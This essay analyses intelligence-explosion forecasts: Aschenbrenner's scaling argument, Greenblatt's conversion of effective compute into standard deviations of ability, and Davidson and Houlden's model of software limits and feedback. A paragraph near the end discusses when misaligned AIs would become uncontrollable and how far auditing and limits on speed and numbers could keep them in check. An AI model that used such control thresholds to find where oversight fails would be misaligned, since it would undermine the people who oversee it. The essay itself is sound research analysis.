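Aschenbrenner's inference holds only if five orders of magnitude of effective compute add about as much ability above human level as they did below it. His main evidence is that scaling has been remarkably regular. He says the trend has held across more than 15 orders of magnitude of effective compute, and he argues that scores on practical tests, such as coding problems, improve just as smoothly when plotted in the right way.

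A smooth curve allows a forecast of the next score, but it doesn't show whether that score represents as much extra ability as the last one, because the scale is chosen to make the curve smooth. The comparison with schoolchildren is meant to provide a measure of ability, but it has no reference point beyond the best human experts. Exam results have the same problem, even when researchers convert them into human standard deviations.

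The models would also have to learn differently. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, developers gained most of the improvement by training larger models to predict text that people had written. Aschenbrenner recognises that this will not be enough, and says the key to surpassing human intelligence will be finding an equivalent of AlphaGo's self-play for language models. He therefore uses the five orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which measure what imitation delivered, to predict the effect of a different method that was still a research problem when he wrote.

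The gain would also come from a different source. Hardware supplied 3.5 to 4 of the orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4, whereas automated researchers would have to find all five in software, using roughly the chips they already had. Aschenbrenner accepts that software gains have a limit, since another 25 orders would imply training a GPT-4-level model with fewer than ten operations, which is impossible. He thinks five is plausible because existing methods are crude and the human brain learns from far less data.

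Aschenbrenner's measure of effective compute leaves out some of what made GPT-4 better than GPT-2. He uses the word "unhobbling" for improvements that let a model use abilities it already has, such as training on human feedback, step-by-step reasoning and access to tools. He cites an Epoch survey that found such techniques were often worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute. METR found that a GPT-4 base model succeeded at 5% of a set of tasks, and that better post-training and tools raised this to nearly 40%. Another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would need gains of this kind in addition to five orders of magnitude of effective compute. Aschenbrenner says in passing that unhobbling gains are probably finite, so a developer may have used up many of them by the time it reaches human level. Each later generation would then improve less than its increase in compute suggests.

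OpenAI's measurements, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), show how far pretraining and ability can diverge. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 2.5 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely options. OpenAI reports the logarithm, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.5.

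In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, hardly improved on GPT-4's score. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The capabilities index had already risen 24 points by GPT-5. Counting generations by pretraining would therefore give almost none for a period when models improved enormously.

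According to Pachocki's account in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year when it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. The new model began to solve long-standing problems in quick succession. Pachocki says that nobody could have known in advance that this ability would appear at that level. He expects further abilities to emerge between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be.

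This is evidence that equal gains in compute do not produce equal gains in ability, but it does not favour a longer chain of generations over a shorter one. Models could go through several generations with no important change and then become superhuman at a whole field in a single generation.

### His forecasts after two years

By November 2026, Aschenbrenner's forecasts had a mixed record. He expected raw training computation to keep growing by half an order of magnitude a year. GPT-4.5 matched that trend, coming out almost two years after GPT-4 with ten times the pretraining computation. But Epoch found that most state-of-the-art models had used less than three times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas two and a half years of growth at his rate would have multiplied it by about 18.

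Aschenbrenner did identify what would make up for this shortfall. In June 2024 he wrote that models could use only a few hundred tokens of reasoning coherently, and that a modest amount of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) might teach them to plan, correct errors and think for longer. Within months, developers had introduced methods of this kind. He guessed that using four orders of magnitude more computation when a model is run might be worth three orders of magnitude more pretraining. He based this on a study of the board game Hex, where 1.2 orders more computation during play replaced about one order of training. Epoch's estimate of a tenfold saving in pretraining suggests that the first reasoning models delivered about one of those three orders.

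Aschenbrenner's biggest worry was that developers would run out of text to train on. The perplexity figures suggest that OpenAI, at least, has found a way around this. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the scores of 13 models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Repeating the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years at the old rate and six months at the new one.

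This curve may be misleading. OpenAI tests the models on a fixed set of data from its own codebase, and it admits that the set is small. It also changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may make earlier scores hard to compare with later ones. Toby Ord suspects that the sudden bend comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. A measurement artefact could produce a single jump, but it would be less likely to explain a steady decline across several later models.

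The acceleration looks like the start of what Aschenbrenner predicted, but according to Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term research and investment in computation, and only partly to automation. The company also says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. This fits the first stage of Aschenbrenner's slower path, in which AI systems would work as uneven engineers in 2026 or 2027 and speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

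Aschenbrenner was too optimistic about how soon AI could work alone. He expected that by 2027 AI systems would complete projects lasting weeks without help. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents were still completing only about a third of four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided. His deadline was still a year away, and in mathematics AI had already gone beyond anything he described for 2027. But his argument depends on AI researchers that can completely replace human ones, because any remaining human work would slow the whole process.

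Pachocki thinks something similar to Aschenbrenner's burst of progress may be close. He notes that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, and he warns of an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027". He proposes that AI companies agree on a limit, based partly on perplexity, and commit not to cross it until they can understand and monitor their models better. Further limits would follow, each with its own conditions. Under this plan, the number of generations between human-level AI and superintelligence would depend on how far apart the companies set the limits.

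## Greenblatt's conversion of compute into human standard deviations

Aschenbrenner's comparison with schoolchildren has no reference point above the best human experts. In June 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried to provide one by estimating how far a tenfold gain in effective compute moves an AI through the range of human ability, then extending the scale past the best humans. Greenblatt calls the post more speculative and confusing than his usual work, but he puts a number on each step, so readers can replace any they disagree with and see how the count of generations changes.

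Greenblatt starts from the full automation of AI research, which he defines as the point where a company could remove all but five or ten of the people doing it and, after a short adjustment, progress would slow by less than 5%. If the company then went as fast as it could for a year, his median guess is that better software would raise effective compute by six orders of magnitude. That is about five years of progress at the old rate, which he puts at 15-fold a year, or 1.2 orders. Aschenbrenner guessed five orders for the same year. Both figures are guesses, so their agreement is weak support for either.

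### What each factor of ten buys

A developer can use a better algorithm to run more copies of a model, to run them faster or to make a smarter model. Greenblatt picks one mixture that he guesses is achievable. For every tenfold gain in effective compute, the developer gets:

- three times as many copies;
- 1.25 times the speed;
- a smarter model, which he measures either as a 20-fold better rank among human professionals or as a gain of about 1.2 SDs.

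Greenblatt does not put everything into intelligence, because some work benefits more from extra workers. The company also has to shorten its training runs to fit enough generations into the year, which favours smaller and faster models. So his six orders of magnitude already depend on a series of new models. The company replaces its best model every two months if each generation gains a factor of ten, or every four months if each gains a factor of a hundred.

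At full automation, Greenblatt guesses, the company could run 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed. The 50 is itself a product: 3 for working all hours without tiring, 5 for thinking faster, 2 for better coordination and 2 for switching between cheaper and more expensive models as the task requires. That makes 60, which he rounds down. Each copy is about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher and perhaps the hundredth-best person in similar professions. Six tenfold gains later, the company has this:

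| | At full automation | Six orders of magnitude later |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a human | 50 times | 200 times |
| Equivalent human workers | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Ability in AI research | 0.5 SDs below the best human | 6.7 SDs above |
| Ability in other research | 1 SD below the best human | 6.2 SDs above |

Greenblatt overstates the growth in the workforce by rounding. Tripling six times gives a factor of 729, but he uses a thousand, and the unrounded figures give about 2.8 billion workers. This doesn't change the conclusion, since either workforce is comparable to the number of humans alive and each worker is far better than any human. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 50% chance that such systems could, within a year, transform technology as much as extreme versions of atomically precise manufacturing would.

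Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence counts the work of all the copies together, and requires more than a hundred thousand person-years of expert work in a year. Greenblatt's AIs do a million person-years of work in their first year, before any improvement. A million separate researchers are not the same as one well-coordinated group, and DeepMind's test covers virtually all tasks, but on a generous reading the company would need no further generations. If the copies' combined work is excluded, the number of generations depends on the quality of the AIs, and the two ways of measuring quality give very different answers.

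### Six standard deviations beyond the best person

In a profession of two million people, ability measured in SDs above the median corresponds to these ranks, assuming a normal curve:

| SDs above the median | Rank among two million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 63 |
| 5 | just above the best person |

Each SD takes a person past fewer colleagues than the last but improves their rank by a larger factor. The first takes them past 700,000 colleagues and improves their rank about threefold, while the fourth takes them past 2,600 and improves it more than fortyfold.

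An AI that is 6 SDs beyond the best professional in the world is 11 SDs above the median one. Its lead over the best professional is one SD larger than the best professional's lead over the median.

Another illustration of the SD scale uses parallel Earths, each with its own two million professionals. The best professional across 500 Earths would be at 6 SDs, and the best across 400,000 Earths would be at 7. On the same normal curve, finding someone at 11 SDs would take about 3 × 10^21 Earths. Greenblatt doubts that this is literally meaningful, because he thinks human brains stop varying at around 7 to 9 SDs. He treats the normal curve as describing some underlying driver of ability that software can keep increasing past the biological limit.

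The rank model avoids this problem with its numbers of Earths because its estimates grow much more slowly. Each tenfold gain in effective compute improves the AI's rank by a factor of 20, so six of them improve it by about eight orders of magnitude. An AI that began as the hundredth-best person in its field needs two of those orders to reach first place. The other six make it the best of a million Earths, which is only about 2 SDs above the best person on one Earth, assuming a normal distribution.

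Greenblatt expresses the difference as a matter of how quickly people who are better than the AI become rare. If $E$ is the number of orders of magnitude of effective compute and $a$ is a constant, the fraction of humans still ahead of the AI is roughly

$$\text{rank model: } 10^{-aE} \qquad\qquad \text{SD model: } 10^{-(aE)^2}$$

In the rank model, each order of magnitude of compute takes the AI past the same proportion of the people still ahead of it, whereas in the SD model that proportion grows each time, because the normal curve thins out faster further into the tail. The models therefore differ most beyond the human range, where there are no people to check them against. An AI starting 1 SD below the best human would need about 18 orders of magnitude to get 6 SDs above the best human in the rank model, but only about six in the SD model.

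Greenblatt prefers the SD model overall because of Go. He guesses that the best Go program anyone could now build with 10^25 FLOP would be three to eight orders of magnitude of effective compute past the point where programs first beat the best human. He thinks it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, and that perhaps no number of Earths would produce someone to match it. In the rank model, a program three orders of magnitude past that point would only match the best player from 8,000 Earths, which is far weaker than he expects. But a program eight orders past it would match the best player from 26 billion Earths, so if the true gap is near the top of his range, beating the best player from a billion Earths is no evidence against the rank model. His argument would then depend on the stronger claim that no number of Earths would be enough.

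Greenblatt expects the rank model to be more accurate near the top of the human range, since AI has historically taken longer to pass the best humans than the SD model predicts. In a field of two million, one step of the rank model up from tenth-best is worth only about 0.6 SDs, half of the SD model's 1.2. A combined model would then have slow progress per generation around human level and faster progress afterwards.

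### Where the figure of 1.2 comes from

Greenblatt describes 1.2 as "maybe a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars". He gets there from four kinds of evidence.

Greenblatt compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams with known human results by converting each model's percentile into SDs and subtracting. GPT-4 was better by 0.5 SDs on the SAT, 1.0 on the quantitative part of the GRE (an American test for entry to postgraduate study), 1.2 on the LSAT (for entry to law school), 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE and 1.9 on Advanced Placement calculus. The average is 1.2, which he calls around 1.

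Greenblatt puts the gap in effective compute between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. GPT-3.5 probably used about a tenth of GPT-4's training compute, and its size was somewhat inefficient for that amount, which widens the gap a little. From the models' exam results, he gets roughly 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per order of magnitude, but single exams range from 0.3 to 1.9. He used the version of GPT-4 that could not see images, which lowers its marks on some exams, and a model close to full marks has little room to show a gain. He also mixes exam candidates with working professionals, who are a different population. He accepts that this is messy but thinks other errors are larger.

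OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 were successive models that reasoned at length before answering. Greenblatt finds each about 1 SD better than the one before on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and on AIME, an American mathematics contest. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and he thinks the step from o1-preview to o1 was plausibly tenfold too.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, allows a check on the step from o1-preview to o1. It places o1-preview at the 62nd percentile of Codeforces competitors and o1 at the 89th. On the normal curve these are 0.3 and 1.2 SDs above the median, a gain of 0.9 SDs. The earlier step to o1-preview from GPT-4o, a model without this kind of reasoning, was larger. It went from the 11th percentile to the 62nd, a gain of 1.5 SDs.

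The tenfold figure refers to reinforcement learning, which may have been a small part of o1-preview's total training compute. If it was 1%, multiplying it by ten would raise the total by only 9%, and a gain of 0.9 SDs would imply an enormous rate per order of magnitude of total compute. That rate would be too high, because reinforcement learning probably produced most of the improvement on programming contests, and a developer can cheaply increase its budget tenfold only while that budget is small. About 1 SD per order of magnitude is a reasonable reading, but it describes one kind of training at a favourable moment.

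Greenblatt read DeepMind's graph of AlphaGo Zero's playing strength during one training run. Between hours 15 and 40, it rose from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat better than the best, a gain of about 1.9 standard deviations (SDs) if there are between 100,000 and a million serious players. The computation grew by a factor of a little under three, or 0.43 orders of magnitude, so the rate is a little over 4 SDs per order of magnitude.

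Greenblatt discounts this rate to between 2 and 4. Progress within one training run can look too fast, partly because developers reduce the size of the learning steps towards the end, and partly because the network is the wrong size for the early stages. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero seems to have needed more computation to reach the same two levels. He also suspects that the original AlphaGo, which began by imitating people, crossed the human range much more slowly. He thinks the rate might be closer to 1 without search during play. That figure may be the better guide to language models, because they cannot search as exactly as a game program can.

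**Brain size.** The highest estimates come from people. Greenblatt takes 1 SD of brain volume to be a 12% increase, and to go with about 0.3 SDs of IQ. A tenfold increase in volume is 20 such increases, because $1.12^{20}$ is about ten. If training compute is proportional to volume, then

$$20 \times 0.3 = 6 \text{ SDs of IQ per order of magnitude}$$

The conversion rate depends heavily on what a larger brain corresponds to in a computer. Developers who make a model ten times larger usually also train it on about ten times more data, which takes a hundred times more computation. If a larger brain is like a larger model trained that way, the rate halves to 3 SDs. A larger brain may also have more synapses per unit of volume. If the number of synapses grows with the square of volume, the rate is again 3. Greenblatt gives 5 for growth halfway between proportional and squared, though the same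 arithmetic gives about 4. His overall range is 2 to 6.

The correlation between brain size and IQ may not be causal either. Ageing shrinks the brain and lowers IQ for other reasons, and harmful mutations may do the same, so some of the 0.3 is not an effect of size. On the other hand, a person with a larger brain gets no more experience to learn from, whereas a developer can add data along with parameters. Greenblatt gives the brain estimate little weight, but it raises his figure above the 1 that language models suggest. He expects AI to move closer to the brain's rate once it is well beyond human level.

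*Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) explains why the comparison is puzzling. Human brains differ in size by less than a factor of two, while language models need much larger increases for a clear improvement, yet people differ a great deal in ability. Either small increases in hardware improve a brain far more than a language model, or something other than size produces most of the difference between people. One commenter on the post compares individual brains to computers with different faulty chips, where the faults can hide the influence of size. The discussion also mentions imaging studies that predict intelligence from many features besides volume. Random faults would not bias Greenblatt's 0.3, which already averages over them. But if people differ in ability mostly because of their wiring, a developer would have to find the equivalent of better wiring, and we can't tell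 from brain volume how much effective compute that is worth.

### How much compute spans the human range

Some other estimates start from the width of the human range and also come out well above 1.2. tickybob (2025), in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, imagined that neuron count explained all differences in intelligence and calculated how much it would then have to vary:

1. The number of neurons in the cortex has an SD of up to 17%.
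2. Brain volume explains at least 5% of the variance in test scores. To explain all of it, the spread in neurons would have to be $1/\sqrt{0.05}$, or 4.47 times as wide, which makes the SD 76%.
3. The most able of ten billion people is about 6.5 SDs above the median, and so would have $1 + 0.76 \times 6.5$, or about 5.9 times the median "effective neuron count".
4. Training a model with six times the parameters efficiently takes about 36 times the computation, or 1.5 orders of magnitude.

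So the 6.5 SDs span about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or more than 4 SDs per order. tickybob infers that, on current trends, superintelligence would follow human-level AI within a few years at most, though he calls this a toy model.

The third step adds 76% of the median effective neuron count for every SD. Commenters asked whether the factors behind intelligence add up or multiply. If each SD instead multiplies the count by 1.76, the genius has 39 times the median rather than six times, and the gap in training computation doubles to about 3.2 orders of magnitude. The rate is then 2 SDs per order of magnitude. tickybob defended adding on the grounds that test scores follow a bell curve, as they would if the factors added up. Another commenter replied that test publishers adjust the scores to produce that curve, so its shape is weak evidence of how ability is distributed.

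A rival claim is that the whole population, from IQ 55 to IQ 145 (3 SDs either side of the average), spans only about two orders of magnitude of effective compute, or roughly 3 SDs per order. The argument compares two S-shaped curves. A person's chance of answering a typical test question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points, and AI's score on a typical benchmark rises from 10% to 90% over about one order of magnitude of effective compute. If the two curves describe the same process, one order of magnitude is worth about 50 IQ points.

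The figures behind these averages vary widely. Questions span 25 to 70 points or more, and benchmarks span half an order to two orders of magnitude of compute. Pairing the extremes gives anything from under 1 SD per order to more than 9. The comparison also partly measures how benchmark designers chose to mix easy and hard tasks, since a wider mix stretches the curve. It gives some reason to think that 1.2 may be too low, but it can't replace the direct comparison of models on exams.

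The most aggressive suggestion is for the very top of the range. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues that doubling training compute is intuitively a bigger change than going from a brain whose basic design is 5.4 SDs above average to one that is 6.4 above. Since a factor of ten is a little over three doublings, that would be more than 3 SDs per order of magnitude. But the post concedes that it is not obvious that a doubling would turn a great physics professor into Einstein. The intuition compares changes to the learning system, and nobody has measured how much ability those changes produce.

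### From standard deviations to generations

The number of generations is the distance to the end point in SDs divided by the SDs gained per generation. Greenblatt's year ends about 6 SDs beyond the best human, while the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence requires 10 in a field of two million. The table below starts 1 SD below the best human, as his AIs do in most fields, so the distances are 7 and 11 SDs. A generation here is a tenfold or hundredfold gain in effective compute, and partial generations are rounded up.

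| SDs per order of magnitude | Evidence near this rate | Generations to 6 SDs beyond the best human (tenfold / hundredfold) | Generations to 10 SDs beyond (tenfold / hundredfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | GPT-4's gain on the SAT | 14 / 7 | 22 / 11 |
| 1.2 | Greenblatt's best guess | 6 / 3 | 10 / 5 |
| 2 | Low end for AlphaGo Zero and for brain size | 4 / 2 | 6 / 3 |
| 4 | AlphaGo Zero's training curve, tickybob | 2 / 1 | 3 / 2 |

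Raising the rate from 0.5 to 4 cuts the number of generations by a factor of roughly five to seven, more than any other choice in the table. The end point and generation size each change it by at most a factor of two. At 0.5, the developer would need 14 to 22 orders of magnitude, and software might reach its effective limits long before that. The chain would then be long, or would stop short of superintelligence until the developer had many more chips.

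The language-model evidence deserves the most weight for the first generations after human level, because it comes from the kind of system that developers are building. It suggests a rate near 1 and a total of three to eleven generations. The Go and brain estimates matter more for later generations, if Greenblatt is right that AI will approach the brain's rate. Each generation would then bring a larger gain than the one before, and the last few might add more capability than all the earlier ones combined.

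Greenblatt has a second method that avoids converting compute into SDs. Its unit is the gap between a median employee at an AI company and the best few researchers, and it measures how long AI takes to cross that gap. If crossing it takes two years at the normal rate of progress, five years' worth of progress would cover 2.5 gaps. He places the median employee 1.5 SDs above the median of the wider field and the best few at 4.5, so each gap is 3 SDs and the total is 7.5. That is close to the 7.2 he gets from 1.2 SDs per order of magnitude of compute over six orders.

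The agreement comes partly from Greenblatt's assumption that AI takes two years to cross the gap. He also considers a case where AI crosses it in one calendar year while AI research runs three times as fast as normal. That counts as three normal years, so five years of progress cover only 1.7 gaps, or 5 SDs. The method will be more useful once AI has matched the best researchers and we know how long that took. Until then, it mainly shows that a slow approach to human level would predict smaller steps afterwards.

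### Whether the extra ability is worth much

The table assumes that every SD beyond the best human is as useful as the ones below. Greenblatt warns in his post that returns may instead fall off sharply just beyond the human range, even if there is no sign of this within it. In some fields, an AI 6 SDs better than the best human might not do much better work.

Differences between people give some reason to expect that returns to ability in AI research won't soon fall off. The best researcher at a leading company seems to be much better than the median one at a large company, especially at getting results from a limited supply of chips. If returns were about to fall off, we might expect the gap between good researchers and the very best to be shrinking already. But 6 SDs beyond the best person is farther than the distance from the median to the best, so the trend within the human range is a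 poor guide to returns that far above it.

Falling returns would make the chain longer if superintelligence means doing far better work, since each generation would add less. If superintelligence means a score in SDs, the number of generations would stay the same, but the final model would be less impressive than one would expect from its score. A ceiling in one field would not necessarily hold the AI back overall, because it could pursue the same goal another way. Greenblatt also thinks the AI might be radically superhuman at some subtasks by the time it matches experts across a profession, in which case different skills could reach their ceilings in different generations.

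The distance also affects how long people could keep control. Greenblatt thinks the AIs at the end of his imagined year would probably be uncontrollable with ordinary methods if misaligned. He thinks people might just barely control AIs 4 SDs beyond the human range by auditing them heavily and strictly limiting their speed and numbers. At 1.2 SDs per order of magnitude, an AI that starts slightly below the best human reaches that level after about four 10x generations, or two 100x generations. At 4 SDs per order of magnitude, it would be well past that level after a single 100x generation.

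## Davidson and Houlden's estimate of how far software can still improve

If an order of magnitude of effective compute adds only half a standard deviation of ability, an AI that starts 1 SD below the best human needs 14 to 22 orders to get 6 to 10 SDs beyond that person. Software may not be able to improve that much. No algorithm will make a pocket calculator think like a top expert, so software improvements must eventually stop yielding more capability from a given amount of computation. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden call that point the effective limits. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, they estimate how much room software has left to improve and how quickly automated researchers would use it up.

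Davidson and Houlden start from an AI that can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That multiplies the company's research labour by 900. The copies are only as good as the company's average researcher, so this AI falls somewhat short of human level. They guess that the best researcher ranks about a hundred times higher. At Greenblatt's 20-fold gain in rank per order of magnitude, closing that gap would use up about 1.5 orders of magnitude.

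### The distance, item by item

Davidson and Houlden use the human brain as a halfway mark. The brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, and 30 years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person uses about 10^24 FLOP to become an expert. They assume that the first fully automating AI takes 10^28 FLOP to train, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest developer could manage by the end of the decade. They also assume that the trained AI does as much research per operation as a brain. On these assumptions, the AI's training is four orders of magnitude less efficient than a human's, and they widen this estimate to a range of two to six.

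They then list the ways in which a learner could improve on the brain.

| Improvement | Factor | Orders of magnitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first fully automating AI to human learning | 100 to 1 million | 2 to 6 | Estimate of the brain's computation, assumed size of a future training run |
| More data than a lifetime provides | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 | Scaling law measured on language models |
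| Only relevant data | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | Hours a day that people spend on focused learning |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 | Guess |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 | Guess |
| More of the changes that make some people cleverer than others | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | Rough link between computation and IQ |
| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Guess |
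| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | Guess |
| All seven improvements on the brain | | 4 to 14, cut to 10 | |
| Total | | 6 to 16 | |

The improvement with the best evidence, and potentially the largest, is a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it is trained on. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla paper found that a language model makes the best use of its training computation with about 20 tokens of data for each parameter. The brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses, so by that rule it would need 2 × 10^15 tokens. A person who takes in one token a second for 30 years gets about 10^9. The researcher Tamay Besiroglu calculated that a model trained by the Chinchilla rule could match the brain with 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation. But the rule describes language models, and a second of sight and sound may well hold far more information than one token.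 Davidson and Houlden accept that the brain may follow a different rule, so their range starts at a factor of ten.

The IQ item is less reliable. Davidson and Houlden suppose that doubling the computation in a lifetime's learning adds about 30 IQ points, so a gain of 100 points is equivalent to a tenfold increase in computation. That implies more than 6 SDs per order of magnitude, which is above Greenblatt's highest figure for brain size. At his best guess of 1.2, the same 100 points would be equivalent to more than five orders of magnitude instead of one. So if each order of magnitude adds less ability than Davidson and Houlden assume, software can probably improve by more orders of magnitude than they estimate.

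The remaining four items are reasoned guesses. Signals in the brain must travel physical distances, the brain cannot reuse one set of connection strengths in several places, and each synapse changes in response only to its neighbours. AI training has none of these constraints, although chips have others, such as slow access to memory. Evolution searches blindly, and the human genome has room for at most about 10^9 bits of design. Copies of an AI could share their internal states directly, whereas people coordinate through language. Davidson has said he estimated gains like these by asking people with relevant expertise how large they might be.

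The low ends add up to 4 orders of magnitude and the high ends to 14. Davidson and Houlden cut the 14 to 10 because it seemed extreme and because some of the items may overlap. They also give a historical reason for doubt. Epoch AI found that better algorithms had cut the computation needed to match GPT-2 by two orders of magnitude in three years, and it found no much larger gain over any period. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it measures how little computation a developer needs to reproduce an old ability, and that amount can't fall below some minimum. The distance to the effective limits concerns how much more ability a developer can get from the same computation. Davidson conceded this when a reader pointed it out.

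### How long a chain the limits allow

The middle of the range is 11 orders of magnitude. Matching the best researcher takes 1.5 of these, which leaves 9.5 for improvement beyond human level, at least in AI research. The table converts this remainder into generations, each a fixed gain in effective compute, and into ability, at Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 SDs per order of magnitude.

| Room for the starting AI (orders) | Room beyond the best human researcher (orders) | Hundredfold generations | Tenfold generations | Lead over the best human at the limits |
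|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.5 | 3 | 5 | 5 SDs |
| 11 | 9.5 | 5 | 10 | 11 SDs |
| 16 | 14.5 | 8 | 15 | 17 SDs |

These are the longest chains that software could produce on a fixed stock of chips. In the middle case, software reaches the AI Futures Project's threshold of 10 SDs only by using up nearly all its room for improvement. In the shortest case it falls short, and the developer would need many more chips to reach the threshold.

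### A loop that speeds up and then slows

How fast AI researchers would cover this distance depends on whether improvements get harder to find faster than the researchers improve. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, illustrates this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers make AI twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and the four researchers that follow need 4.5 months to write 18. Each doubling takes longer than the one before, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in six weeks, and if papers per doubling keep growing at that rate, every later doubling takes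 three-quarters as long as the one before. In theory, infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months.

A doubling of software means any improvement as useful as being able to run twice as many copies of the AI. Forethought uses $r$ for the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress speeds up if $r$ is above 1, meaning each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last, and slows down if $r$ is below 1.

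Davidson and Houlden build their estimate of $r$ in steps:

1. Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency in image recognition doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers.
2. Efficient training also lets a developer make smarter models, which they count as twice as useful. This raises $r$ to 2.8.
3. Better post-training raises it to about 4.
4. The stock of chips for experiments would no longer grow, which lowers it to about 3.
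5. Growing hardware has let researchers pick easy gains at each new scale. OpenAI's estimate, which largely avoids this effect, has efficiency doubling every 16 months, against nine in Epoch's. Multiplying by 9/16 gives 1.7.
6. Returns will worsen as software approaches its limits. They subtract 0.5 for the progress they expect by 2030, which leaves 1.2.

Only the first figure and the ratio in step 5 come from measurements, and Epoch's range for the first is 0.8 to 2.4. Step 6 assumes the limits are about ten orders of magnitude away, so an error in that distance would also change $r$. Davidson and Houlden allow for a threefold error either way, which gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for $r$.

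The model itself is very short. If software takes a time $T$ to double, the next doubling takes

$$T_{\text{next}} = T \times 2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}$$

Here $p$ measures how much extra researchers help when they work in parallel. Its median value is 0.3, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 23%. Each time software doubles, $r$ falls by a fixed amount, chosen so that $r$ reaches zero at the effective limits.

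If $r$ starts at 1.2, each doubling at first takes about 3% less time than the one before. But $r$ loses a sixth of its value and reaches 1 a sixth of the way to the limits, after a little under two of the 11 orders of magnitude. By then the pace is at most about a third above its starting level. After that, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and halfway to the limits each takes 15% longer. The acceleration lasts longer if $r$ starts higher, and at a starting value of 3.6 it continues for 72% of the distance.

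Davidson and Houlden assume that $r$ falls steadily, and they say this could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early if the next improvements require experiments too large for the available chips. Returns might also hold up until the last order of magnitude.

### How much progress fits into a year

Davidson and Houlden also had to choose a starting speed for their model. Surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic calculation suggested that full automation would make software progress 10 to 28 times faster. They chose a lower estimate, with a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements. They assume that software has supplied half of recent AI progress, so making software progress eight times as fast would make overall progress four times as fast, even with no new chips.

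They then ran the model many times with values drawn at random from their ranges.

| Progress at recent rates | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least ten years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the first column to 60% and 20%, and warn readers not to trust more than one significant figure. At the recent rate of tenfold a year, three years of progress is three tenfold generations. OpenAI took about three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and about three more to get from there to o3. Ten years of progress would require both distant limits and an $r$ that stays high for most of the way to them. Greenblatt's millionfold gain in a year lies between the two rows, so in this model it is possible but probably less likely than not.

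The simulation leaves out growth in the number of chips, which would add to progress. In a variant where AI takes over research gradually over five years, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, mainly because Davidson and Houlden start this version earlier, when software is further from its limits and returns are better.

### Retraining and the length of a generation

In the median simulation, software initially doubles every eleven days. A developer can apply some improvements immediately, such as better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a model, but has to train a new model to use a better training algorithm. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that Davidson calls rough, puts the training time of a leading model at about three months. At eleven days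 per doubling, the algorithms used to train the model would be about eight doublings out of date when training finished.

The developer can avoid this by using some of its gains to shorten the runs. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the developer can train a smarter model in the same time or match the current model in half the time. Eth and Davidson give an example in which training runs take two months and algorithms become 30 times as efficient. The developer could cut the run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to make the next model more capable.

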